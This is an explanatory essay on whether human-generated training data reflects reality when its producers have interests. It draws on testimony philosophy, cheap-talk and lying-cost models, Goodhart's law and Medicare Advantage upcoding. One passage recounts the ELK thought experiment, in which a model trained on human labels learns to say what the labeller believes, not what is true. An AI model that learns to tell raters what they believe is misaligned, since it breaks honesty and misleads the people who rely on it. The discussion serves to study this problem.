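# Whether human-generated training data represents the world when its producers have interests of their own

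## What the assumption says, and why interest differs from ordinary error

Most machine learning systems depend on data that people produce. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from web pages, books and forum posts. An image classifier learns from pictures that workers have labelled, and a hospital's risk model learns from the notes and codes that its staff enter. Developers usually treat this data as a record of how things are. They call its reference values "ground truth", although in machine learning these values are often what somebody said. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) point out in *Position* that in remote sensing, where the term has a history, it can mean a direct measurement at ground level as opposed to a reading interpreted from a distance.

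A data producer is any person or organisation whose statements, labels, ratings or records become data. A producer has an interest when it gains or loses something depending on what goes into the data, whether or not it means to mislead anyone. A report is what the producer puts on record, as distinct from the fact it describes. If interests shape reports, a model trained on those reports may learn the interests along with the facts, and it is not obvious when a developer can separate them.

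### How a model learns from reports

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed a language model a very large body of text (the pretraining corpus), have it estimate the probability of each next word, and adjust its internal numbers to make the word the author actually wrote more probable. With labelled data, the target is the label. Neither method checks the model's output against the facts being reported, so the model can learn those facts only if the reports depend on them in some known way. If every seller of used cars writes "excellent condition" about every car, a model that fits the listings perfectly learns how sellers write but nothing about the cars. If sellers instead write "excellent" for sound cars and "good" for bad ones, the words mislead a naive buyer, but anyone who knows the code can work out a car's condition.

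Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates the gap by asking what happens when you break a mirror. A crude model answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. The advanced model is doing its task correctly, because its task is to predict how a text ends, and texts about broken mirrors tend to end that way. Labelling answers as right or wrong helps, but it creates another gap. If developers label a long list of answers and get one wrong, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits all the labels, while the rule "say what the labeller believes" does. Without that mistake, both rules would fit equally well, and the labels would not favour either one. This is only a thought experiment, but the reasoning applies to any system that learns from human judgement.

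There is some evidence that models learn the report in place of the fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a premise. The models sometimes neglected the premise and relied on whether the conclusion appeared in their training text. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023), in *Truth Machines*, cite an experiment in which a model often gave a common name such as "America" when the right answer was Namibia, a rarer word in its training data. Frequency in the training data matters here, and people with a motive to publish are likely to publish more.

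*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that the usual training objectives would produce some errors even if the corpus contained none. A model's falsehoods therefore do not prove that its data were bad. The assumption discussed here concerns only the data.

### Four kinds of human data

Most of a pretraining corpus is web text, which people wrote for readers, customers, voters or friends, and hardly ever for a model. WebText2, a collection used to train the early GPT models, consists of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, so Reddit's communities decided what was included.

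Developers pay people to label and rate items. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries annotated ImageNet, a standard collection of images. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to choose the best of several answers. Developers use such judgements, called preference data, to adjust a model after pretraining. OpenAI's researchers warned, as Högberg and colleagues recall, that these 40 people did not represent everyone the model would affect.

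User feedback is the data customers produce as they use a system, such as prompts, ratings and corrections. OpenAI used a selection of real customer prompts to train InstructGPT. Munn and colleagues note that early users had to know about and join a waiting list, and that heavier use required a credit card, which probably skewed the prompts toward developers and entrepreneurs.

Institutions create administrative records, such as medical files and census returns, for their own purposes. Hospitals may apply the same label differently, and the people who could explain a file are often gone by the time a developer reuses it. An institution may also receive money or avoid blame depending on what the record contains.

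### Three versions of the assumption

"The data reflect reality" can be read as a much stronger or weaker claim. On the strictest reading, producers are truthful and the developer can take each report at face value. "Truthful" can mean that a person says what she believes or that what she says is correct, and taking reports at face value requires both.

A looser version of the assumption allows producers to be wrong, as long as their errors are unrelated to their interests. Tired annotators click the wrong box, and clerks transpose digits. Radiologists disagree with each other about the same scan, and sometimes with their own earlier reading of it. Any single report may be wrong, but a developer who collects enough of them should get close to the truth.

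The most permissive version of the assumption allows errors to follow the producers' interests, provided the developer knows the errors' direction and size. If sellers in some market always overstate a figure by 10 per cent, a buyer can divide it by 1.1. In general, the developer needs a source model, which specifies how likely a given producer is to make a claim if it is true and if it is false. With that model, the developer can begin to draw inferences from a biased source. The developer can even treat a text purely as a communication act, a record that someone said something, and leave open whether the claim is true.

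Correction fails for the seller who writes "excellent" about every car, because his report does not vary with the car's condition. It also fails when nobody kept the information it needs. In a much-used mushroom dataset that Högberg and colleagues describe, the labels came from a field guide, and the compiler put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. This was sensible caution, and we know which way it shifts the labels. But the dataset does not record which mushrooms were doubtful, so later users cannot undo the choice.

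Data are faithful when a developer can recover the facts from them, either directly or after a known correction. Truthful producers are one way to get faithful data. The looser versions of the assumption describe other ways, which require less of producers but more of whoever uses the data.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

The difference between ordinary error and interest shows up most clearly in an average. Let the true value be t, and let each of n producers report t + b + e. Here e is noise, which differs from one producer to the next, is independent between them and averages zero; b is a bias that all of them share because they share an interest. The average of the reports is then t + b plus the average of the noise. If the noise has variance σ², its average has variance σ²/n, and the typical (root-mean-square) error of the whole is

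√(σ²/n + b²)

Only the first term contains n. For example, a product might have a true quality of 60 out of 100, and reviewers who received it free might rate it 5 points too high on average, with a noise standard deviation of 10.

| Number of reports | Noise in the average | Shared bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.0 |

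Going from 100 reports to 10,000 cuts the noise by a factor of ten but the total error by only about 2 per cent. The average of five equally noisy reports from reviewers with no stake would have a typical error of 4.5, which is lower than the error from averaging any number of reports from reviewers with a stake.

More reports make the estimate look more certain without removing the bias. An analyst who does not know about the free samples would compute a 95 per cent range from the noise alone. With 4 reports, that range typically runs from about 55 to 75, which includes the true value. With 10,000 reports, it narrows to between 64.8 and 65.2, which excludes the true value.

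Interests can also oppose each other. If half the reviewers rate a product 5 points too high and the other half, who work for a rival, rate it 5 points too low, the biases cancel. With a split of 70 to 30, a bias of 2 points remains. The result depends on how many people each side can muster, which need not depend on the product's quality. Sometimes there is no opposing side. In the blog post *Principles for Honest Language Models*, Nixon argues that taboos make everybody lie habitually about certain subjects for fear of ostracism. He offers no measurements and several of his examples are contentious, but if he is right about even a few subjects, the corpus contains almost no one with the opposite incentive on those subjects.

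Interest is not the only source of shared error. Munn and colleagues give the example of a machine trained only on European texts from before 1500, which would place the earth at the centre of the universe. The people who wrote those texts were mostly just mistaken. So the looser version of the assumption also requires that producers do not all make the same mistake. Interest-driven bias differs from ordinary error in that one can often guess its direction from who stands to gain. A producer may also change the report once someone starts correcting for the bias, whereas a badly calibrated thermometer does not respond to being corrected for.

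Common quality checks do little to correct for producers' interests. ImageNet kept an image if enough annotators agreed on it. Requiring agreement screens out careless clicks, but it doesn't screen out a bias the annotators share.

### Three routes from interest to data

The most obvious way for producers' interests to distort data is through false reports, as when the owner of a car that has been in a crash writes that it never has. Organisations that pool data to train a model can also pad their contributions with made-up data. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025), a paper on how to deter this, simulates 20 participants with 2,500 genuine questions each, or 100 participants with 500 each, and lets a dishonest participant add questions made up by a small language model.

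In selective reporting every item may be true, as when a restaurant frames its good reviews and throws the bad ones away. A producer can also leave the reporting alone and change what gets measured. This is gaming, which means spending effort on improving a measure without improving the thing it should measure. For example, a driver may brake for a speed camera and accelerate once past it, so the camera's readings are exact but a poor guide to how fast he drives.

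Requiring producers to be truthful rules out only the car owner. A developer who deleted every false sentence from a dataset would still have the restaurant's reviews and the camera's readings, and either can be the source of b in the formula.

### Trust as something earned or as a default

Philosophers discuss the same difficulty as the problem of testimony, or when a person may believe something because somebody else said it. David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we should trust reports only as far as our experience shows that they usually match the facts, because nothing else connects the two. He considered testimony suspect when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, hesitate or insist too forcefully, or "have an interest in what they affirm".

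Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1764), argued instead that people have an innate principle of credulity, which he described as "a disposition to confide in the veracity of others" (quoted in *T. Reid's argument*, a teaching page). If credulity came from experience, he reasoned, it would grow with experience, but small children believe nearly everything. According to *Reid on Testimony and Perception*, he compared testimony with the senses because both are fallible and we should trust both unless we have a reason not to.

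Their successors still divide along this line, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the objections to each camp. Hume's side requires positive reasons for trust that do not themselves rest on testimony. But to check Alice I may have to ask Bill, and to check Bill I may have to ask Carly, and few people have the time or means to verify much history or medicine for themselves. On this view, a traveller also seems unjustified in believing a stranger who tells her the way to her hotel. On the view of Reid's side, a reader who knows nothing against an anonymous blogger is entitled to believe him, which strikes critics as gullible.

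Plain pretraining is less selective than Reid was, because it fits every sentence, even when there is reason to doubt it. Developers who filter or reweight their sources can take such reasons into account. When they know that a producer has a stake, Hume and Reid would probably give them similar advice, because both would treat that interest as a reason for doubt. The two philosophers differ over pages whose authors are unknown, and the web has many of these.

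In practice, Hume's demand also runs into the circle of Alice and Bill, because Bill's agreement adds little if both have the same interest. Munn and colleagues quote a warning that algorithms for finding the truth among conflicting sources may "simply find consensus amongst sources as opposed to the truth". The way out is an independent measure of the same fact, one that the interested producer cannot influence. Some fields have such measures. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that more than 50,000 biologists had deposited in a shared databank since 1971, according to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025). Those biologists presumably had career interests, but another laboratory can determine the same structure again.

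Hume also saw that an interested witness need not be a liar. A religious enthusiast may imagine he sees "what has no reality". Neighbours who see two young people together twice say the couple will marry, because they enjoy spreading such news and being the first to tell it, and many who pass it on no doubt believe it. Hume offers observations here rather than experiments, but interest could plausibly shape belief by affecting what a person notices, how hard she checks and when she stops looking. A founder may sincerely overestimate next year's sales, and her error shifts the average exactly as much as a lie of the same size would.

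This limits what paying sources for honesty can achieve. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) calls a payment scheme truthful if sources expect the highest reward for reporting the data they believe to be correct. Such a scheme would get the founder to report the estimate she believes, which is too high.

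## What can be inferred from a report by someone with a stake

Whether a founder sincerely overestimates her sales or a seller lies about his car, the reader has to decide how far the report should change her mind. The standard tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the source says X if X is true, divided by the probability that the source says X if X is false. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, then takes a simple form:

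odds on X after the report = odds on X before it × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, because the source was equally likely to say X either way.

### Weighing a single report

Let X be "this car has never been in a crash", and suppose the following made-up figures. A mechanic with no stake in the sale says X for 90 per cent of uncrashed cars and, by mistake, for 10 per cent of crashed ones. The seller says X for 95 per cent of uncrashed cars and 85 per cent of crashed ones. A buyer who starts at even odds would reason as follows.

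| Report | Probability if X is true | Probability if X is false | Likelihood ratio | Buyer's new belief in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic says X | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 for X | 90% |
| Mechanic denies X | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 against X | 10% |
| Seller says X | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 for X | 53% |
| Seller denies X | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 against X | 25% |

The seller describes uncrashed cars correctly more often than the mechanic does, but his assertion of X is almost worthless as evidence because he would probably have said the same about a wreck. His denial of X, which admits to a crash, is much stronger evidence, since he has little reason to admit to a crash that never happened. Statements against interest are useful evidence for the same reason, and their strength depends on how rarely the source makes them by mistake. If the seller wrongly admitted to a crash for only 1 uncrashed car in 100, instead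 of 5, his denial would have a ratio of 15 against X and would be stronger evidence than the mechanic's.

The reader also has to know which claims would benefit the person making them. A car's owner gains from a high valuation when he sells it and from a low one when he pays tax on it, so "it's worth very little" goes against his interest in an advertisement and serves it on a tax form. If a dataset keeps the sentence but doesn't record which kind of document it came from, the reader can't judge how much weight to give it.

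Suppose ten people who all profit from the sale inspect the car and say X. Suppose also that their reports are independent given the fact, meaning that once we fix whether the car crashed, one person's report has no bearing on another's. The ratios then multiply, and the combined ratio is (0.95/0.85)^10, or only about 3, which moves the buyer from 50 per cent to 75. A buyer who mistakes the ten for disinterested mechanics computes 9^10, about 3.5 billion, and becomes almost certain. About twenty of these interested sources provide as much evidence as one mechanic, and a single denial among them cancels about ten assertions. If the ten copied one another, even a ratio of 3 would be too high.

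A reader can still work out whether X is true from a large enough number of interested sources if she knows how likely they are to say X when it is true and when it is false. Out of 1,000 such people, about 950 will say X if it is true and about 850 if it is false, so she can tell which from the count. Like dividing a seller's figure by 1.1, this correction requires knowing how much the sources' interests affect their reports. If she knows only that people in this trade say X "about nine times in ten", a count of 900 doesn't help her tell whether X is true.

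### When honesty and interest leave the same record

In statistics, an identification problem arises when two explanations give every possible set of data the same probability, so that no amount of data can favour either. Suppose that every source has the same interest. X may be true and the sources honest, saying X 95 per cent of the time and slipping up otherwise. Or X may be false, and the sources say X 95 per cent of the time because that serves their interest. Any run of assertions and denials is equally likely in both cases, so the reader's odds between them do not change, however many reports there are.

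Even a slight suspicion that sources share an interest greatly weakens the evidence their agreement provides. Suppose ten sources agree on X, and a reader thinks it 99 per cent likely that they are all disinterested mechanics and 1 per cent likely that they all share the seller's interest. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is then about 180, compared with 3.5 billion if she had no such suspicion. At 50 per cent suspicion, it is about 5. If X were false, ten independent mechanics would all make the same mistake only once in ten billion times, so a unanimous error would almost certainly come from a shared motive. The probability of such a motive therefore limits how strongly unanimity can support X.

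Choosing between explanations that fit the reports equally well requires information from outside them. The most direct source is an independent measure. A buyer could compare the repair records of 200 cars with their advertisements and estimate the 0.95 and the 0.85 herself, provided that the sellers she checked behave like those she didn't. Prior knowledge of the reporter's interest also helps. A commission agreement shows the direction of a salesman's bias, but rarely its size.

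The third way is to find sources with opposed interests. Suppose a rival dealer gains if the buyer believes the car has crashed, and his probabilities mirror the seller's. If the rival concedes that the car never crashed, his concession has a ratio of 3 for X, and together with the seller's assertion it gives about 3.4. But if each man says what suits him, their ratios multiply to exactly 1, so in this example the buyer learns something only if one of them speaks against his own interest.

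### How much a biased sender can convey

The probabilities so far described fixed habits. Real producers often choose their words based on how they expect readers to respond, and readers know this. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a way of writing and a way of reading such that neither side gains by changing alone. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, notes an extreme case. If the choice of message has no direct consequences for the sender, and he always wants the reader to do the same thing, no equilibrium is informative, because he would send whichever message made the reader most likely to do it, whatever the facts.

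Many interests are milder than that. A professor may want an employer to overrate a student somewhat, but not so much that the student gets a job he can't do. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what someone with this kind of interest can convey, and the best-known case of their model can be solved with school algebra.

The fact being reported is a number t, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees t and sends a message that nobody can check. The reader sees only the message and chooses an estimate a. Her loss is (a − t)², so she wants a to equal t. The sender's loss is (a − t − b)², so he wants a to equal t + b. His message affects his loss only through her estimate. Both know b.

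Let b be 1/20. If the reader believed every number she heard, a sender who saw 0.50 would say 0.55. If she then took 0.05 off every claim, he would say 0.60, and so on. Precise claims therefore cannot stay credible, but the sender can still be believed if he reports only which of several intervals contains t. The reader's best estimate is then the middle of that interval. To raise her estimate, he would have to claim the next interval, which may raise it further than he wants.

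The intervals have to be of the right size for this to hold. Consider a sender whose t falls exactly on the boundary c between an interval of width w below and one of width v above. He must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise senders just to one side of the boundary would switch. The reader's two estimates are c − w/2 and c + v/2, and he is indifferent when his favourite estimate, c + b, lies halfway between them:

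c + b = c + (v − w)/4, so v = w + 4b

Each interval must be wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 1/5 when b is 1/20. Three intervals fill the line from 0 to 1 if w + (w + 1/5) + (w + 2/5) = 1, which gives w = 2/15 and puts the cut points at 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals would not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 6/5, so the most informative equilibrium has three messages.

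| Message | t lies between | Width | Reader's estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 and 2/15 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| "Middle" | 2/15 and 7/15 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "High" | 7/15 and 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Across all values of t, the reader's root-mean-square error is 0.13, compared with 0.29 if she heard nothing. The sender wants high estimates, and as with statements against interest, the less a message serves him, the more precisely the reader can infer the fact from it.

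As b grows, fewer intervals fit. Even two require w + (w + 4b) = 1, which is possible only if b is below 1/4. When b is at least a quarter of the whole range, the reader does best to ignore the sender. When b = 1/100, up to seven messages fit. These are upper limits, because every game of this kind also has an equilibrium in which the sender babbles and the reader pays no attention. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the original article, found incorrect statements in its proof that such interval equilibria exist, but they supplied a correct proof and the theorem stands.

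The derivation does not depend on what the messages literally mean. In *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides that derives the three-message case, Dean (2017) remarks that the sender could use the names of football teams. The sender could also say "t is exactly 1" whenever t is above 7/15. Almost every such claim would be false, but a reader who knew the practice would learn exactly as much as from the truthful "t is above 7/15".

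In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) apply the model to machine learning. A user submits some version of a private dataset to a learner, which then chooses a model. In their example, which uses data on loan applicants, the learner's best model gives income and credit score a weight of 1/3 each, while the user would like 13/30 each. They prove that with a single weight, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the user's data can influence the learned model only if the conflict, b, is below 1/4. With several weights, some influence survives however large the conflict if the learner's prior expectations are symmetrical in every direction, because the two sides disagree along only one direction and reports about the others remain credible.

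Their learner, however, treats the dataset as a strategic message and takes into account the user's reasons for choosing it. Ordinary pretraining does not do this, so these results describe what a sophisticated learner could extract from data supplied by interested parties and are not evidence that current training extracts it.

Adding a second sender helps, though less than one might hope. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, describe work by Krishna and Morgan in which two biased experts reveal everything, as long as their biases are not too large. If their messages disagree, the reader responds in a way that hurts both. But Battaglini later showed that, when the fact is a single number, this depends on the reader drawing implausible conclusions from messages she never expected to hear. Lu (2017) required equilibria to survive a broad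 range of beliefs about small errors in what the senders observe, and found that such equilibria again convey only intervals. Lu's results still favour consulting senders whose biases are small and opposite, so a developer choosing sources would do better with two mild partisans on opposite sides than with two fierce ones.

### When lying costs something

Misreporting usually has some downside for the person who does it. A taxpayer risks an audit, a manager has to spend time falsifying the accounts, and many people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty for lying to the same model. A sender who sees t and claims r loses k(r − t)², where k sets the size of the penalty. Kartik's example of someone who might face such a penalty is a stock analyst whose firm also does underwriting business with the company he rates. The firm's business pushes his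 recommendations up, but his pay and reputation depend partly on being right.

In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost everybody exaggerates and the reader isn't systematically fooled, because she expects it. For most of the range each value of t leads to a different claim, so she can work backwards. A sender raises his claim until a slightly bigger lie would cost him more than he gains from the higher estimate. Solving that condition gives the reader a decoding rule:

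t = r − (b/k)(1 − e^(−kr/b))

Take b = 1/4, where claims would convey nothing if lying had no penalty, and k = 1, so that a lie of a given size hurts the sender as much as a reader's estimate that misses his target by the same distance. The reader decodes a claim of 0.5 as 0.28, a claim of 0.7 as 0.47 and a claim of 0.9 as 0.66. Although all three claims are false, she recovers the true value exactly from each.

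This breaks down near the top of the range. To stand out from the senders below, each sender has to claim more than they do, until no higher claim is available. In this example, everyone whose t is above about 0.66 says 1, and the reader's best estimate for all of them is 0.83. Her typical error over the whole range is still 0.06, compared with 0.29 when nothing deters lying. Claims come close to the truth when the deterrent is very strong, but most senders make the highest claim when there is almost none.

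How much a reader can infer from an exaggerated report depends partly on whether the scale has an upper limit. Kartik recalls showing with Ottaviani and Squintani that on a scale without one, even a slight disincentive to lie lets the reader recover every true value. By that reasoning, exaggerated prices should be easier to decode than exaggerated star ratings, because a reviewer who gives five stars to something ordinary cannot give a higher rating to something excellent.

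Exaggeration is stable because readers who expect it discount honest reports too. If a sender who sees 0.5 reports 0.5, the reader takes it to mean 0.28. When Kartik allows silence, there is an equilibrium in which keeping quiet doesn't help either, because the reader assumes the worst. So every sender bears the penalty for lying, even those whose lies deceive nobody. Any producer who is honest by temperament will mislead readers in a trade where they expect exaggeration.

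### Whether faithful data need truthful producers

Kartik's false claims are faithful data over most of their range, because a reader who knows b and k can recover t from them. So producers don't have to be truthful for their data to be faithful, and truthfulness is not always enough, as the plain speaker in the inflating trade shows. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) define lying and deception separately in *Truth and Deception*. A sender lies if his message departs from what the language prescribes for the facts, and he deceives if the reader ends up believing something other than what he believes. A rational reader can see through a predictable exaggeration, while a literal truth can mislead her if she expects bias.

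They then ask what happens if literal falsehood and misleading carry separate penalties, in a setting where the available words fit the facts badly. In one of their examples, an employer wants to know an applicant's ability, but résumés describe grades, degrees and past jobs, which also reflect many other things. If only literal falsehood is punished, the applicant's exaggeration reflects those other things too, whereas a penalty for misleading the employer gives him a reason to filter them out.

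Suppose, in their equations, that ability and the irrelevant part of the credentials vary equally among applicants, that each applicant knows his own ability, and that the penalty for lying and his gain from looking better are both 1. With no separate penalty for deception, the employer can account for half of the variation in ability. Adding a deception penalty of 1 raises this to 72 per cent, but it also raises the average exaggeration from 0.5 to 0.62 standard deviations of ability. The résumés become more informative even though they are less truthful, so a developer who filtered them for literal accuracy would prefer the less informative set.

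In these models, a report need not be truthful, but it must vary with the fact, and the reader must know how it varies. The first requirement limits faithful data, since a sender with bias b above 1/4 and no cost of lying fails it however clever the reader is. The second requirement faces a more practical objection.

### Readers who do not know the interest

In the basic versions of all these models, the reader knows what the sender wants. Aryal and colleagues explicitly assume that each side's interests are common knowledge, as are the learner's prior expectations about the data. Someone reading an anonymous product review may not know whether the writer has a stake, and probably cannot quantify it if he does. A developer with billions of web pages has a harder problem, because no single correction fits them all. Lowering every review by the amount that suits the paid ones would make the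 honest ones too low.

Even a rough estimate of b helps. In the earlier example, where reviewers rate a free product 5 points too high, a reader who subtracts 3 is off by 2 points instead of 5. If b varies between reviewers, a reader with enough reviews needs to know only its average.

People often fail to use even what they know. In the experiments that Blume and colleagues survey, the players know the rules and the payoffs, yet senders tell the truth more than is in their interest and readers believe them more than they should. Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz let sellers describe an asset as low, medium or high in quality when the conflict of interest was so strong that, in theory, no buyer should have listened. Buyers listened anyway and often bid more than the asset was worth. Cai and Wang found the same mixture of honesty and credulity in a game closer to Sobel and Crawford's. They also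 found that less information got through as the players' interests moved apart, which is one of the theory's main predictions. The theory seems to predict the direction of this effect correctly but to underestimate how much information gets through, at least among volunteers playing for small sums.

Disclosing a source's interest only partly solves the problem. Chung and Harbaugh ran an experiment in which decision makers only partly discounted a biased expert's recommendation. They conclude that openness about an expert's incentives can improve communication but does not guarantee unbiased advice. In theory, disclosure can also do harm. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare experts who must reveal their bias with experts who need not, and find many cases in which both sides do better without disclosure, because an expert whose large bias is hidden can communicate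 more precisely. That result concerns an expert who adapts to what the reader knows, so it gives a developer no reason to discard information about who paid for an existing text.

The case for plain truthfulness is also stronger the less the reader knows about b. In an extension of their model, Bertomeu and Cheynel let the sender's gain vary in a way that the reader cannot observe. His exaggeration then varies too, so she cannot tell whether a high report reflects a high true value or a strong motive to exaggerate. A penalty for lying reduces that variation and can make his reports more informative, even though it makes them less informative in the basic model.

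## How a measure comes to reflect the reward attached to it

A reader who cannot observe how much a sender stands to gain cannot tell whether a favorable message reflects merit or the sender's motive. Tying rewards to a measure creates this problem on a large scale, even when nobody writes anything false. Suppose a school board values mathematical knowledge, and children who know more mathematics score higher on a test. The board begins to pay schools according to their scores. Teachers respond by spending more lessons on the kinds of question that appear in the test and on how to guess when time runs out. Scores then rise faster than knowledge, and faster in some schools than in others, so a high score becomes less reliable evidence of knowledge.

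The economist Charles Goodhart described this outcome in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. Officials had observed stable relationships between the money supply and other quantities, such as interest rates, and hoped to control one through the other. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) quotes his warning that a stable pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is more absolute than Goodhart's warning of a tendency, whose strength depends on the circumstances.

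The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. He thought test scores could be good indicators of achievement under ordinary teaching, but that once they became the goal of teaching, they would lose this value and also make the teaching worse.

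### What happens to the work nobody measures

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the shift in effort in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker has several tasks, and her employer can measure some of them better than others. The tasks compete for her time and attention, so when the reward for one rises, she gives up more by working on the others.

Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them between arithmetic, which is tested, and reasoning, which isn't. On a flat salary, she will split her time as the school asks. If the school adds a bonus for arithmetic scores, however small, she can earn more without working longer by moving hours from reasoning to arithmetic, so she will move all of them. If pupils need both subjects, the school does better without the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom used this kind of argument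 to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they can easily measure part of the output.

The example is extreme, because most teachers care about their pupils and would move only some of their hours. But the same pressure exists wherever pay depends on only part of a job, as when raters who are paid by the item hurry. The damage in the example would occur even if the test still measured arithmetic perfectly. Anyone who wants to use the scores as data also needs to know whether they still show who is good at arithmetic.

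### How higher stakes change what a score measures

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study people who differ in two ways, namely in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how cheaply they can improve on it for show. A simple version of their idea is

y = x + m·g

where y is a person's score, x is her true quality, g is her ability to game the score and m is the size of the stakes. If x and g are independent, their variances add up, and the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality is

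var(x) / (var(x) + m² var(g))

Because m is squared, doubling the stakes quadruples the variance due to gaming. If quality and gaming ability vary equally among people, the formula gives the following results.

| Stakes (m) | Share of variance from quality | Share from gaming | Correlation between score and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.71 |
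| 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 0.32 |

At m = 2 the score mostly reflects gaming ability, but it may still be useful to some people. A company looking for a consultant to raise its website in search results would learn more from rankings that everyone competes over than from rankings nobody cares about, while a person looking for the most relevant website would learn less.

Averaging several of a student's scores leaves m·g where it was, because a good tutor helps her with every test.

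The formula contains the variance of g but not its average, so the result depends on how much people differ in their gaming. Suppose three students would score 50, 60 and 70 without preparation. If a course adds 10 points to each score, they get 60, 70 and 80. A college that knows about the course can subtract the 10 points, and one that doesn't will still rank the students correctly. But if the weakest student's family buys a course that adds 30 points, the middle student's family buys one that adds 15, and the strongest student's family buys nothing, the scores are 80, 75 and 70, and the ranking is reversed. Equal inflation can still lose information if the scale has a maximum, because the best students then bunch together at the top, as the exaggerating senders do in Kartik's model of lying.

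Quality and gaming ability may also be correlated. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik suggest that wealth helps students both learn and prepare for tests, while sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. At m = 1, a correlation of +0.5 between the two traits would raise the share of variation in quality that the score explains from 50 to 75 per cent, and a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 25 per cent. Fake reviews therefore probably make a score less informative than the same amount of test preparation would.

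The stakes also depend on how many people use the score. If landlords and employers start looking at a credit score that only banks used before, a borrower has more reasons to improve it, and the score may become less informative to the banks even though they have changed nothing. In their earlier article, Frankel and Kartik describe this as a harm that new observers impose on existing ones. A developer who finds that a public record predicts well should therefore ask who else will start using it.

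### Diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers older people, pays for similar patients in two ways. In the traditional programme, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, and the diagnosis they record does not affect most of these payments. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private plan a sum for each member that depends partly on a risk score calculated from the member's recorded diagnoses. Plans would profit from attracting only healthy people without this adjustment, but it also means that a plan earns more when its doctors record more conditions.

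In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) separated the effect of coding from any difference in health between the people who choose each programme. They looked at the average score of everyone in a county as more of its residents joined private plans. That average doesn't change if people keep the same scores when they switch programmes, whoever they are, so if it rises, the private plans must be coding the same people more heavily. They found that members of private plans had scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than they would have had in the traditional programme. Inflation was highest in plans owned by doctors, according to UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion Annually*, a press release about an earlier version of the work.

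More recent official estimates fall in the same range. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that people in private plans had scores about 14 per cent higher than similar people in the traditional programme in 2024, and projects a gap of about 10 per cent for 2026. MedPAC attributes the decline to a new risk model, which the government phased in from 2024 to 2026 to reduce the effect of coding differences. By law the government must also cut all private plans' scores by at least 5.9 per cent, and it has never cut them by more. MedPAC expects the scores to remain about 4 per cent too high after the cut, at a cost of $22 billion.

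A uniform cut cannot correct every plan's scores, because plans inflate them by different amounts. In 2024, 16 per cent of members were in plans whose inflation was smaller than the cut, while eight organisations had scores averaging more than 20 per cent above traditional Medicare levels. After the cut, a plan whose scores were 20 per cent too high is still about 13 per cent too high, and a plan that codes as doctors in traditional Medicare do ends up 5.9 per cent too low. The cut makes the average more accurate, but it leaves the ranking of plans unchanged and underpays those with little or no inflation.

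MedPAC includes fraud among the causes of the gap, but also more complete documentation, so these figures do not measure how many diagnoses are false. Doctors in the traditional programme may leave out conditions that don't affect their pay, so some of the extra codes may make the record more accurate. Each programme's record reflects its own payment rule, and neither is an independent measure of how ill people are. A model trained on both records without information about how each programme pays could wrongly predict that people become sicker when they join a private plan.

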